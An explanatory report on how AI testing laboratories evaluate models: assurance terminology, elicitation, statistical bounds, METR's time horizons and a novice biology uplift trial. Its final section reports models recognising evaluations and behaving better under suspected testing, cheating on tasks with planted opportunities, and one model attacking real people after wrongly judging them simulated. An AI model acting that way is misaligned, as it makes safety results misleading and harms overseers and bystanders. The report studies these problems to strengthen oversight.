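# AI testing laboratories: how they test models, check developers' risk assessments and inform decisions

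## What AI testing laboratories are and what they do

AI testing laboratories are organisations whose main work is to test artificial intelligence systems, or to check claims about them, so that other people can rely on the results. Some belong to governments, some are nonprofits and some are businesses. Most of the recent ones focus on large general-purpose models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build those models are developers, though newspapers often call them "AI labs".

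The field is young. METR, a nonprofit that studies how well AI models can work without human help, dates its earliest model report, on GPT-4 and Claude, to March 2023. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, the first state-backed body of its kind. By July 2026 nine countries and the European Union had institutes in a common network, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

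Laboratories do three jobs. First, they measure what AI systems can do or tend to do. The British institute, for example, found that two recent models whose files anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Second, they check developers' reasoning, as METR did when it reviewed a report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. Third, they inform decisions about whether to release, buy, insure or regulate a model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the British and American government institutes, when testing models, found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

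### One claim, five activities

A developer might claim that its new model does not give novices real help with a dangerous task, such as growing a pathogen. Testing, risk assessment, audit, certification and assurance can all address that claim, and people often confuse them, partly because one laboratory may do several of them for the same model. The terms that distinguish them come from product standards and are older than the AI industry. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international glossary, lists claims among the things an assessor can examine, along with products, processes and people.

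**Testing.** *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US measurement agency NIST, defines testing as finding out one or more characteristics of a thing by a specified procedure. AI researchers usually call a planned test an evaluation. The most direct evaluation of the novice claim is a human uplift study, described in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The laboratory recruits people without relevant training and sets them all the same task. It gives some of them the model and the rest only existing tools such as internet search. The task has to be a harmless substitute because no laboratory can ask volunteers to make a weapon.

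If 12 of 50 people finish the task with the model and 11 of 50 finish without it, the test result is those two numbers and a record of who the people were, how long they had and which version of the model they used. It does not include a judgement that the model is safe. Carnahan and Phelps write that a test includes no statement that the thing tested meets a requirement; somebody else has to make that statement, based on the test and perhaps much else. Because uplift studies are slow, laboratories also use quicker methods, such as sets of questions that a second model marks automatically. The institute treats the results of these methods as indications of what human studies would find, and warns against making strong claims based on them alone.

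**Risk assessment.** Someone then judges from the result how likely and how severe the harm is. The result alone is not enough for this judgement. With groups of fifty, chance could hide a true advantage of more than fifteen percentage points. The stand-in task may be easier or harder than the real one. A determined person would work for months, where the volunteers had perhaps a day, and might know ways around the model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute uses the term "risk modelling" for mapping how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and holds that nobody can turn evaluation results into risk assessments without it. It also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about another. Two careful people could therefore accept the results of 12 and 11 and still disagree about the danger. For a new model,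 the person making the judgement usually works for the developer.

**Audit.** An auditor checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, using records that the public cannot see. The criteria may come from the company's own safety policy, a law or good industry practice. To check the novice claim, an auditor would ask for the study plan and the raw data. These could show whether the volunteers used the model that the company later released, and whether the company ran several studies but published only the most favorable one. If the public report has redactions, the auditor would also check whether the reasons for them are sound. A developer that follows a weak safety policy can still pass an audit against it, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards as well.

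**Certification.** A certificate is a formal statement by an independent body, after a review, that something meets specified requirements. Carnahan and Phelps have a different name for the same statement when the manufacturer makes it: a supplier's declaration of conformity. A developer that announces that its model falls below its own danger threshold has made a declaration of that sort, however many outside testers it thanks. (Accreditation is different again, since it concerns the competence of the laboratory.)

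To certify the novice claim, a certifier would need a set requirement, perhaps a named task and a maximum permitted advantage over internet search. The requirement would also have to cover the right things. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, which cannot be confidently called electrically safe under a standard that covers the cord but ignores the heating element. AI has no settled standard, even a partial one. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that the criteria for passing or failing a model were often implicit and differed between organisations. Before February 2025, the AI Security Institute had judged the science too immature for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Testing has advanced since then, but the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) still refers to developing practices that could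 later inform formal standards.

**Assurance** is the broadest of the five terms. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces it to accountancy and describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system or an organisation. Its purpose is to give someone outside the developer justified confidence in a claim. A health ministry worried that a model could help novices work with pathogens might get its assurance from the uplift study, the developer's risk assessment and an auditor's opinion of both, along with a date after which it should no longer rely on any of them.

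Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to describe how much confidence such a bundle deserves. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and reserve the highest for audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out such audits. The UK government is stricter, saying that "without standards we have advice, not assurance." By that measure, much of what laboratories now supply about the most capable models is expert advice. It may be very good advice, but a minister would be wrong to treat it as a certificate.

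### Who does the testing

The **government institutes** test models mainly to help governments anticipate developments in AI. Britain's is a directorate of the science ministry and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It has examined whether models help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether they can act autonomously in ways that limit human oversight, how they affect people's beliefs, and how well their safeguards withstand attack. Developers also receive findings, which they can act on before release. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. That cooperation looked uncertain in September, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the two companies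 would not submit new models to the institute.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts consider the change more aspirational than accurate. The centre is part of NIST and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google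 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. ExecutiveGov reported that developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see the models' underlying abilities.

The centre also tests foreign models without being invited to. NIST lists assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* focuses the evaluations on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it also includes guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation and securing US dominance of international standards. A laboratory with such goals can have an interest in how American and foreign models compare, even if it is independent of every developer.

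Among the **nonprofits**, METR has the longest public record. It lists fifteen model reports up to September 2026, twelve produced in partnership with the developer and three, all on Chinese models, with no company involvement. It also reviews developers' own risk assessments. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people they work for, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. All three address the public as well as developers, and much of their influence depends on what they can publish.

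France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, is an older type of testing laboratory, the **national measurement laboratory**. It has assessed AI since 2008 and reports more than 1,500 evaluations of products such as voice assistants, video surveillance, medical devices and air traffic systems. Its clients make, install or use these products, and they typically want to know whether a particular one works reliably enough for the market and the regulator. LNE also certifies AI development processes. Since France created INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, LNE has been one of the four bodies that coordinate the institute's technical work.

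**Commercial test houses** sell testing to whoever needs it. The classic example is Underwriters Laboratories. Brundage and colleagues observe from its history that manufacturers will pay for certification voluntarily when buyers avoid products without it. An employee of UL Solutions, its modern commercial relative, co-wrote their paper. Commercial testing of AI is newer and narrower. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI in 2025 to evaluate GPT-5's cyber abilities, and firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs specialise in trying to break models' safeguards.

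### The case for outsiders, and its limits

Without outside testers, the company that profits from releasing a model also decides whether it is safe to release. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this can put on a developer's safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date. A close-knit team acting in good faith can also talk itself out of its doubts. Other industries have long recognized the need for independent testing. US rules require it for children's products, and ANSI, the American standards institute, suggests it where the risks of failing to meet requirements are high. ANSI regards a testing laboratory as independent only if it has no interest in the supplier or in the use of the product.

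Developers could help by publishing more, but that cannot settle something like the novice claim. The details that matter most include the exact task, the questions the model answered and the weak points in its safeguards, and publishing them in full would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Even if everything were public, most readers could not judge whether the stand-in task was a fair one. An expert has to read the confidential evidence and report a conclusion that everyone else can use. State laboratories have a further advantage because they can draw on government knowledge about real attackers.

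The evidence that outsiders make a difference is encouraging but somewhat one-sided. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale, but their source is the annual report of the institute's own ministry. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would do some of the auditing it recommends. Nobody has shown how many of the faults that outsiders found would have been caught by the developers themselves.

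Developers know their systems best. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, accepts that a company assessing itself has better access to the relevant material, that internal evaluation was more mature than external evaluation, and that outside evaluators often start from the company's own work. It also reports a software industry group's warning that self-assessments would be less thorough if companies were forced to publish them. The group has an obvious interest, but the worry is reasonable. It is a stronger argument against compulsory publication than against confidential outside review. NTIA concluded that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough.

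According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside testers can only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. They rarely get more than a few weeks, sometimes only days, and have a fraction of the developer's computing power and staff. The AI Security Institute asks developers for their internal results to calibrate its own. So developers' internal tests come first and are usually more thorough. Outside testers then repeat the important ones, run tests the company did not think of, and question its reasoning.

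These handicaps weaken evidence that a model is safe far more than evidence that it is dangerous. If a laboratory with one week and an ordinary customer's access finds that the model gives novices real help, that seriously weakens the developer's claim. If the same laboratory finds no such help, the claim is only slightly stronger, because a tester with more time or a more patient criminal might have found some.

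## How a laboratory turns a risk into a measured result

A laboratory can observe only what an AI model does on particular tasks under particular conditions. It cannot cause a harm in order to measure the risk directly, so it needs a chain of reasoning that connects those tasks to the harm. The chain has eight steps, starting with a description of how the harm could occur and ending with a comparison between a result and a threshold for action. A mistake at an early step carries through to the final number, however careful the later work is.

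Suppose a government worries that criminals with little technical skill could use a model to shut down a hospital's computers.

### From a harm to a set of tasks

Testers first describe who would carry out the attack, what they would have to do and what stops them now. They draw on security specialists, records of past attacks and, in a government institute, intelligence about real criminals. They end up with a list of stages, such as getting into the network, spreading from one machine to others and disabling them before anyone reacts. The AI Security Institute notes that detailed work like this often needs highly sensitive information, so outsiders can seldom check it. The most common fault is leaving out a possible route of attack, which then goes untested. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not list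 possible misuses systematically.

For each stage, the testers then name what the model would have to contribute. In the hospital example, one contribution might be finding and exploiting a flaw in unfamiliar software without expert help. "Hacking skill" would be too vague to test.

The laboratory also has to decide what kind of property to measure. A capability test measures what a model can do when a skilled person tries hard to make it perform. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do when nobody is pushing it towards a bad outcome. It might check, for example, whether an AI agent that looks after a hospital's servers switches off the security logs because they slow down its work. A safeguard test measures how much effort an attacker needs to get past the developer's protections, such as trained refusals and filters on the model's answers.

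Results from these tests are not interchangeable. A capability result is normally a success rate, while a tendency result is the frequency of some behaviour across many ordinary situations. A safeguard result might be the number of hours experts worked before the protections failed. If a model refuses to attack a practice network, a careless laboratory could count the refusal as a failure and report that the model lacks the skill. An attacker who found a way around the refusal could then use a skill the laboratory had missed.

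Next, specialists build tasks that a model cannot complete without the property in question. Each task needs instructions, a computer environment and a scoring rule. To test cyber skills, the AI Security Institute makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find something hidden in a target computer system. A program can score each attempt because the model either finds the flag or does not. But testers are tempted to choose tasks that are easy to score, and these can be less realistic. For example, a practice target usually lacks the security team that a hospital may have watching its systems.

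Tests also often contain plain mistakes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an overhaul of a set of 170 tasks that the laboratory had relied on since early 2025. METR removed 15 of them and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat.

### Getting the model's best attempt

A model that receives one plain request and no tools may fail a task that it would complete with a command line, a better prompt and fifty tries. Determined criminals would make that effort, so a capability test has to include it. Testers call this elicitation. They rewrite prompts, adjust the settings that control how much the model's answers vary, train the model further on similar problems and find ways around its safeguards. They also put the model in a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools, receive the results and choose its next step.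 They then fix this set-up for the real test.

Too little elicitation makes a dangerous model look weak, and no laboratory can be sure that it has done enough. Early in its history, the AI Security Institute wrote that it was a long way from being able to claim that its methods came close to what a well-motivated attacker could achieve. Even small differences in the set-up can affect results. When METR moved its tasks from its own testing software to Inspect, a free framework from the AI Security Institute, it ran the same five models on both systems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old one.

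Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. If testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use to score the model, it gets help that it would not have with a new problem. METR therefore adjusts its set-up on a small set of practice tasks, then tests the model on a separate, larger set.

Most of this effort would ruin a test of tendency. A tester who coaxes an agent into switching off the logs learns that coaxing works, but not how often the agent would switch them off unprompted.

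### Scoring and comparison with people

METR has the model make six independent attempts at each task, about a thousand in all, and programs score them. Software and then human reviewers look for attempts in which the model cheated. The reviewers also check that the model had a large enough computing budget. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

Open-ended answers need more judgement to mark. At the AI Security Institute, specialists write a marking guide, a second model applies it, and staff calibrate that model against marks given by human experts. Errors still occur, for example when the guide leaves out a valid solution and a good answer receives a bad mark.

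A success rate then needs a baseline. If a model completes 40% of a set of cyber tasks, readers should know whether a professional would complete 90% of them or 10%. The right comparison group depends on the harm. In the hospital example, the most relevant baseline is what unskilled criminals can do without the model. If the concern is that a model could replace expert attackers, it should be compared with experts. The laboratory also has to decide whether participants may use the internet, how long they have and how they are rewarded for doing well. If participants don't try hard, the model will look more capable than it is.

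### Uncertainty, rare failures and thresholds

A laboratory that repeats a test, with the same tasks or new ones, will get a somewhat different result. It should therefore give a range with each result and explain which errors the range includes. Most ranges cover chance variation in which tasks were chosen and how the model performed on each attempt. They leave out errors that are hard to express as a probability, such as unrealistic tasks or a failure to draw out the model's full ability.

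The range matters most when nothing has gone wrong in the test. Suppose that testers put the hospital agent through 300 independent trials and it never switches off the logs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is just under 1%. (Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.) An agent that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty, and it would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. The tested agent may fail much less often, or never, but 300 trials cannot show that. To bring the upper bound down to one failure in a million, the laboratory would need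 about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use, and both assumptions are often wrong. If the 300 trials are 30 situations repeated ten times each, they may contain little more information than 30 trials, and 30 clean trials only lower the upper bound to nearly 10%. The bound does not apply to situations the trials did not cover, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in real use.

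In the last step the laboratory compares the result, with its range, to a threshold. The AI Security Institute's goal is to define in advance which results would count as crossing one. Advance definition is important because people who want to release a model can find reasons to move the threshold once they have seen the score. If the threshold lies inside the range, the test has not settled the matter. (Risk managers, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, use "risk evaluation" for the judgement of whether a risk is acceptable, not for the tests.)

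Crossing a threshold may lead only to more testing. In a pilot at the AI Security Institute, staff started with automated tests that took a few days. If a result was worrying, they spent one or two weeks testing the model more closely, using elicitation designed for it. If the concern remained, experts could spend several more weeks on it and add a study with human participants.

### METR's time horizon

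METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measurement in AI testing. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The main worry behind it is autonomy, because a model that can finish long technical projects without human help could also carry out harmful ones or speed up AI development.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and a program can check the answers. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that a few very slow attempts do not distort much. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and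 failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b is the slope, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability of success is one half. The logarithms are base 2, so each doubling of the task length changes the odds of success by the same factor.

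Take a horizon of 27 hours and, purely for illustration, a slope of 0.6. A task of 108 hours is two doublings above the horizon. The exponent is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. Other lengths work the same way:

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success of the model |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 13.5 hours | 65% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
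| 54 hours | 35% |
| 108 hours | 23% |

The model is thus far from reliable on tasks at its 50% horizon. With this slope, it would reach 99% success only on tasks of about eight minutes or less. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a capable newcomer. An employee who already knew the project would often be faster, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for such a person.

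One weakness of the curve is the usual assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined results for 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both gains are tenfold. Outside that range, the assumption held fairly well.

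### Why the measurement is getting harder

By early 2026 the best models were close to the top of METR's scale. The test METR introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. In March, METR's Ajeya Cotra put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The model solved so many of the tasks that too few hard ones remained to locate its limit. If a safety policy had set a threshold of 40 hours, nobody could have said with confidence which side of it the model was on. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

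METR's November 2026 update therefore uses harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

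Longer tasks can be hard enough that models fail again, but they make the human times used for comparison less reliable. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most human times in the new set are estimates. The 27-hour figure depends partly on the accuracy of those estimates, and repeating the model's attempts would not reveal an error in them.

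*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by a pseudonymous analyst (ErnestScribbler, 2026), estimates how much this kind of error matters. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the ranges by only 14%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that shifts all the horizons alike does not change the trend. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which the analyst had no data to check.

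The choice of tasks affects both the horizon and the doubling time. When METR overhauled its tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for an older version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Policymakers can be confident that horizons are growing fast, but they should not attach much weight to a difference between, say, 20 and 27 hours.

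Another problem, which more money would only partly solve, is that the work models still do badly tends to be work that no program can score. METR included some of this work in November. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's own research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are making some progress even on this kind of work. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But METR has only a few such tasks, and experts have to judge each answer, so there is not yet enough data to fit a reliable curve.

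### Whether the test measures what the claim is about

A horizon of 27 hours measures performance on well-specified technical tasks with checkable answers. Readers often apply it to work in general, which recent evidence suggests is a mistake. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the study. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of general capability.

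In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data released by OpenAI and Google to estimate the time horizon on real work at 80% reliability. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The comparison is rough because Naam derived the longer figures from Epoch's index instead of measuring them with METR's tasks, and because some of the real assignments may have been impossible for anyone. Still, errors from these sources would have to be very large to account for the whole gap.

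Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what the claim is about. The term comes from educational and psychological testing, where a "construct" is something that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, of which experts with PhDs answer only 65% correctly.

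If a model does very well on GPQA, Salaudeen and colleagues mostly accept that it can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, because experts wrote the questions and results carry over to other graduate-level tests. They want more evidence for the claim that it can answer specialised questions across the sciences, because the test omits medicine and engineering, and choosing from given answers is easier than producing one. The score gives little support to the claim that developers like best, that the model has graduate-level reasoning ability. To establish that, someone would have to show that high scorers also do well on reasoning problems outside science and in different formats. Even if the questions are excellent, validity depends on the claim that the score is used to support.

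The same difficulty affects the earlier claim that a model gives novices no real help with a dangerous biological task. Models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, but a novice in a laboratory also needs steady hands, has to notice when something has gone wrong, and may not know what to ask.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants had to complete five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions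 for the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the extra safety filters that would normally block some answers, so the trial tested their capability more than their safeguards.

The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of the three central tasks. Four people in the group with models completed them (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. But with only nine successes among 153 people, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The 95% range for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

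Other results suggest there may be a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. On this evidence, a large benefit from these models is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

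The trial also recorded how ordinary people use a model, which automated tests miss. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with models became less convinced that the models were helping. Some could not get accurate answers to specialised questions. An expert might have done better with the same models, so a low score in a novice trial and a high score on a written test can both be correct.

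Results of this kind go out of date quickly. The models in the trial were already more than six months old when Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, and the result cannot replace a test of the much stronger models that have appeared since. It is still a useful check on the quicker methods because it shows how far a written test can overstate the practical help a model gives.

METR tried a smaller, faster design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigning participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task, and because it compared one model with another, it cannot show how much either model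 helps someone who would otherwise have no AI model.

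## Why a test result may not describe the system in use

A test with realistic tasks and careful scoring can still mislead. A model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, or it may reach the right answer by cheating. The developer may also change the product after the test, so that the result describes a system nobody uses. The hospital agent that completed 300 trials without switching off the security logs could fail in use for any of these reasons.

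### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or a temptation placed where the model is bound to find it. If training rewarded caution in situations that looked like tests, a model that detects these clues may act more cautiously than it would in ordinary use, even without a plan to deceive anyone.

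The ability is widespread. In research on whether models would sabotage safety work, the AI Security Institute found that every model it tested could, when asked, reliably tell the test scenarios from records of real use. In December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its tests of models before release. One of them, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

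Considering that it might be under test does not necessarily change how a model behaves. Similarly, a shop assistant who wonders whether a customer is a company inspector may still serve them as usual.

Other published figures measure different things, so they cannot be compared with the 96%. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its own automated tests and reported evaluation awareness in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It counted only cases where the internal readings linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how much to adjust the safety results.

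A low figure is not necessarily good news either. Most laboratories count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, the working text it produces before it answers or acts. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found such mentions in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may write about its suspicions less often. Models can suspect a test without writing about it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity found suspicion that the written reasoning did not mention.

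### Does suspicion change behaviour?

Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they suspect a test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it (*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, 2025). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), found a similar pattern in a small experiment using a task with a deliberately placed opportunity to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line in the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

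A study published by OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found the opposite pattern. It compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six models handled them worse in tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The gap was widest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real work.

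A model may also misbehave because it believes nothing in a simulation can do harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during a cyber test at the AI Security Institute, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

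The effect varies with the model and with what the model infers the test is about. Laboratories have no general correction they can apply to their results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested.

### How far suspicion could stretch a bound of 1%

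The worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose that the hospital agent switches off the logs at a rate p when it does not suspect a test, and never does so when it does. If it suspects a share s of all tests, the laboratory will measure a failure rate m:

m = (1 − s) × p, so p = m / (1 − s)

The 300 clean trials gave an upper bound of about 1%. If the agent suspected it was being tested 96% of the time, as Mythos 5.2 did in the institute's test, only about 12 of the 300 trials would have shown how it behaves in use. The true rate could then be as high as 0.01 / 0.04, or 25%.

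That figure depends on several assumptions. The agent must suppress every failure when it suspects a test, and it must never suspect one in real use. The few tests that it fails to recognise must also be as likely to provoke a failure as ordinary work is. The first assumption matters most. If suspicion prevents only a share c of the failures, the formula becomes p = m / (1 − s × c), and the possible rate falls quickly:

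| Share of failures that suspicion prevents | True rate that a measured bound of 1% would allow |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| A quarter | 1.3% |
| Half | 1.9% |
| Nine tenths | 7.4% |
| All | 25% |

The drop from 34% to 7% in peralice's experiment is a reduction of about 79%, and a reduction of that size here would allow a true rate of 4.2%. But the experiment used one task, a different model and an explicit announcement of the test, so it is only a rough guide to how large the effect can be.

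The second assumption is also doubtful. A model that is quick to suspect a test may do so in real use too. If the hospital agent mistook half of its real work for a test, its failure rate in use would be 12.5%, not 25%. If it suspected a test equally often in both settings, the measured rate would be accurate. If suspicion makes a model behave worse, as Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest it can, the true rate could be lower than the measured one.

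The real figure may therefore be far lower than 25%. But the 1% bound assumes that suspicion has no effect. To keep that bound, the laboratory would have to show that this is true, for instance by comparing trials in which the model raised the possibility of a test with trials in which it did not.

### More realistic tests and a look inside the model

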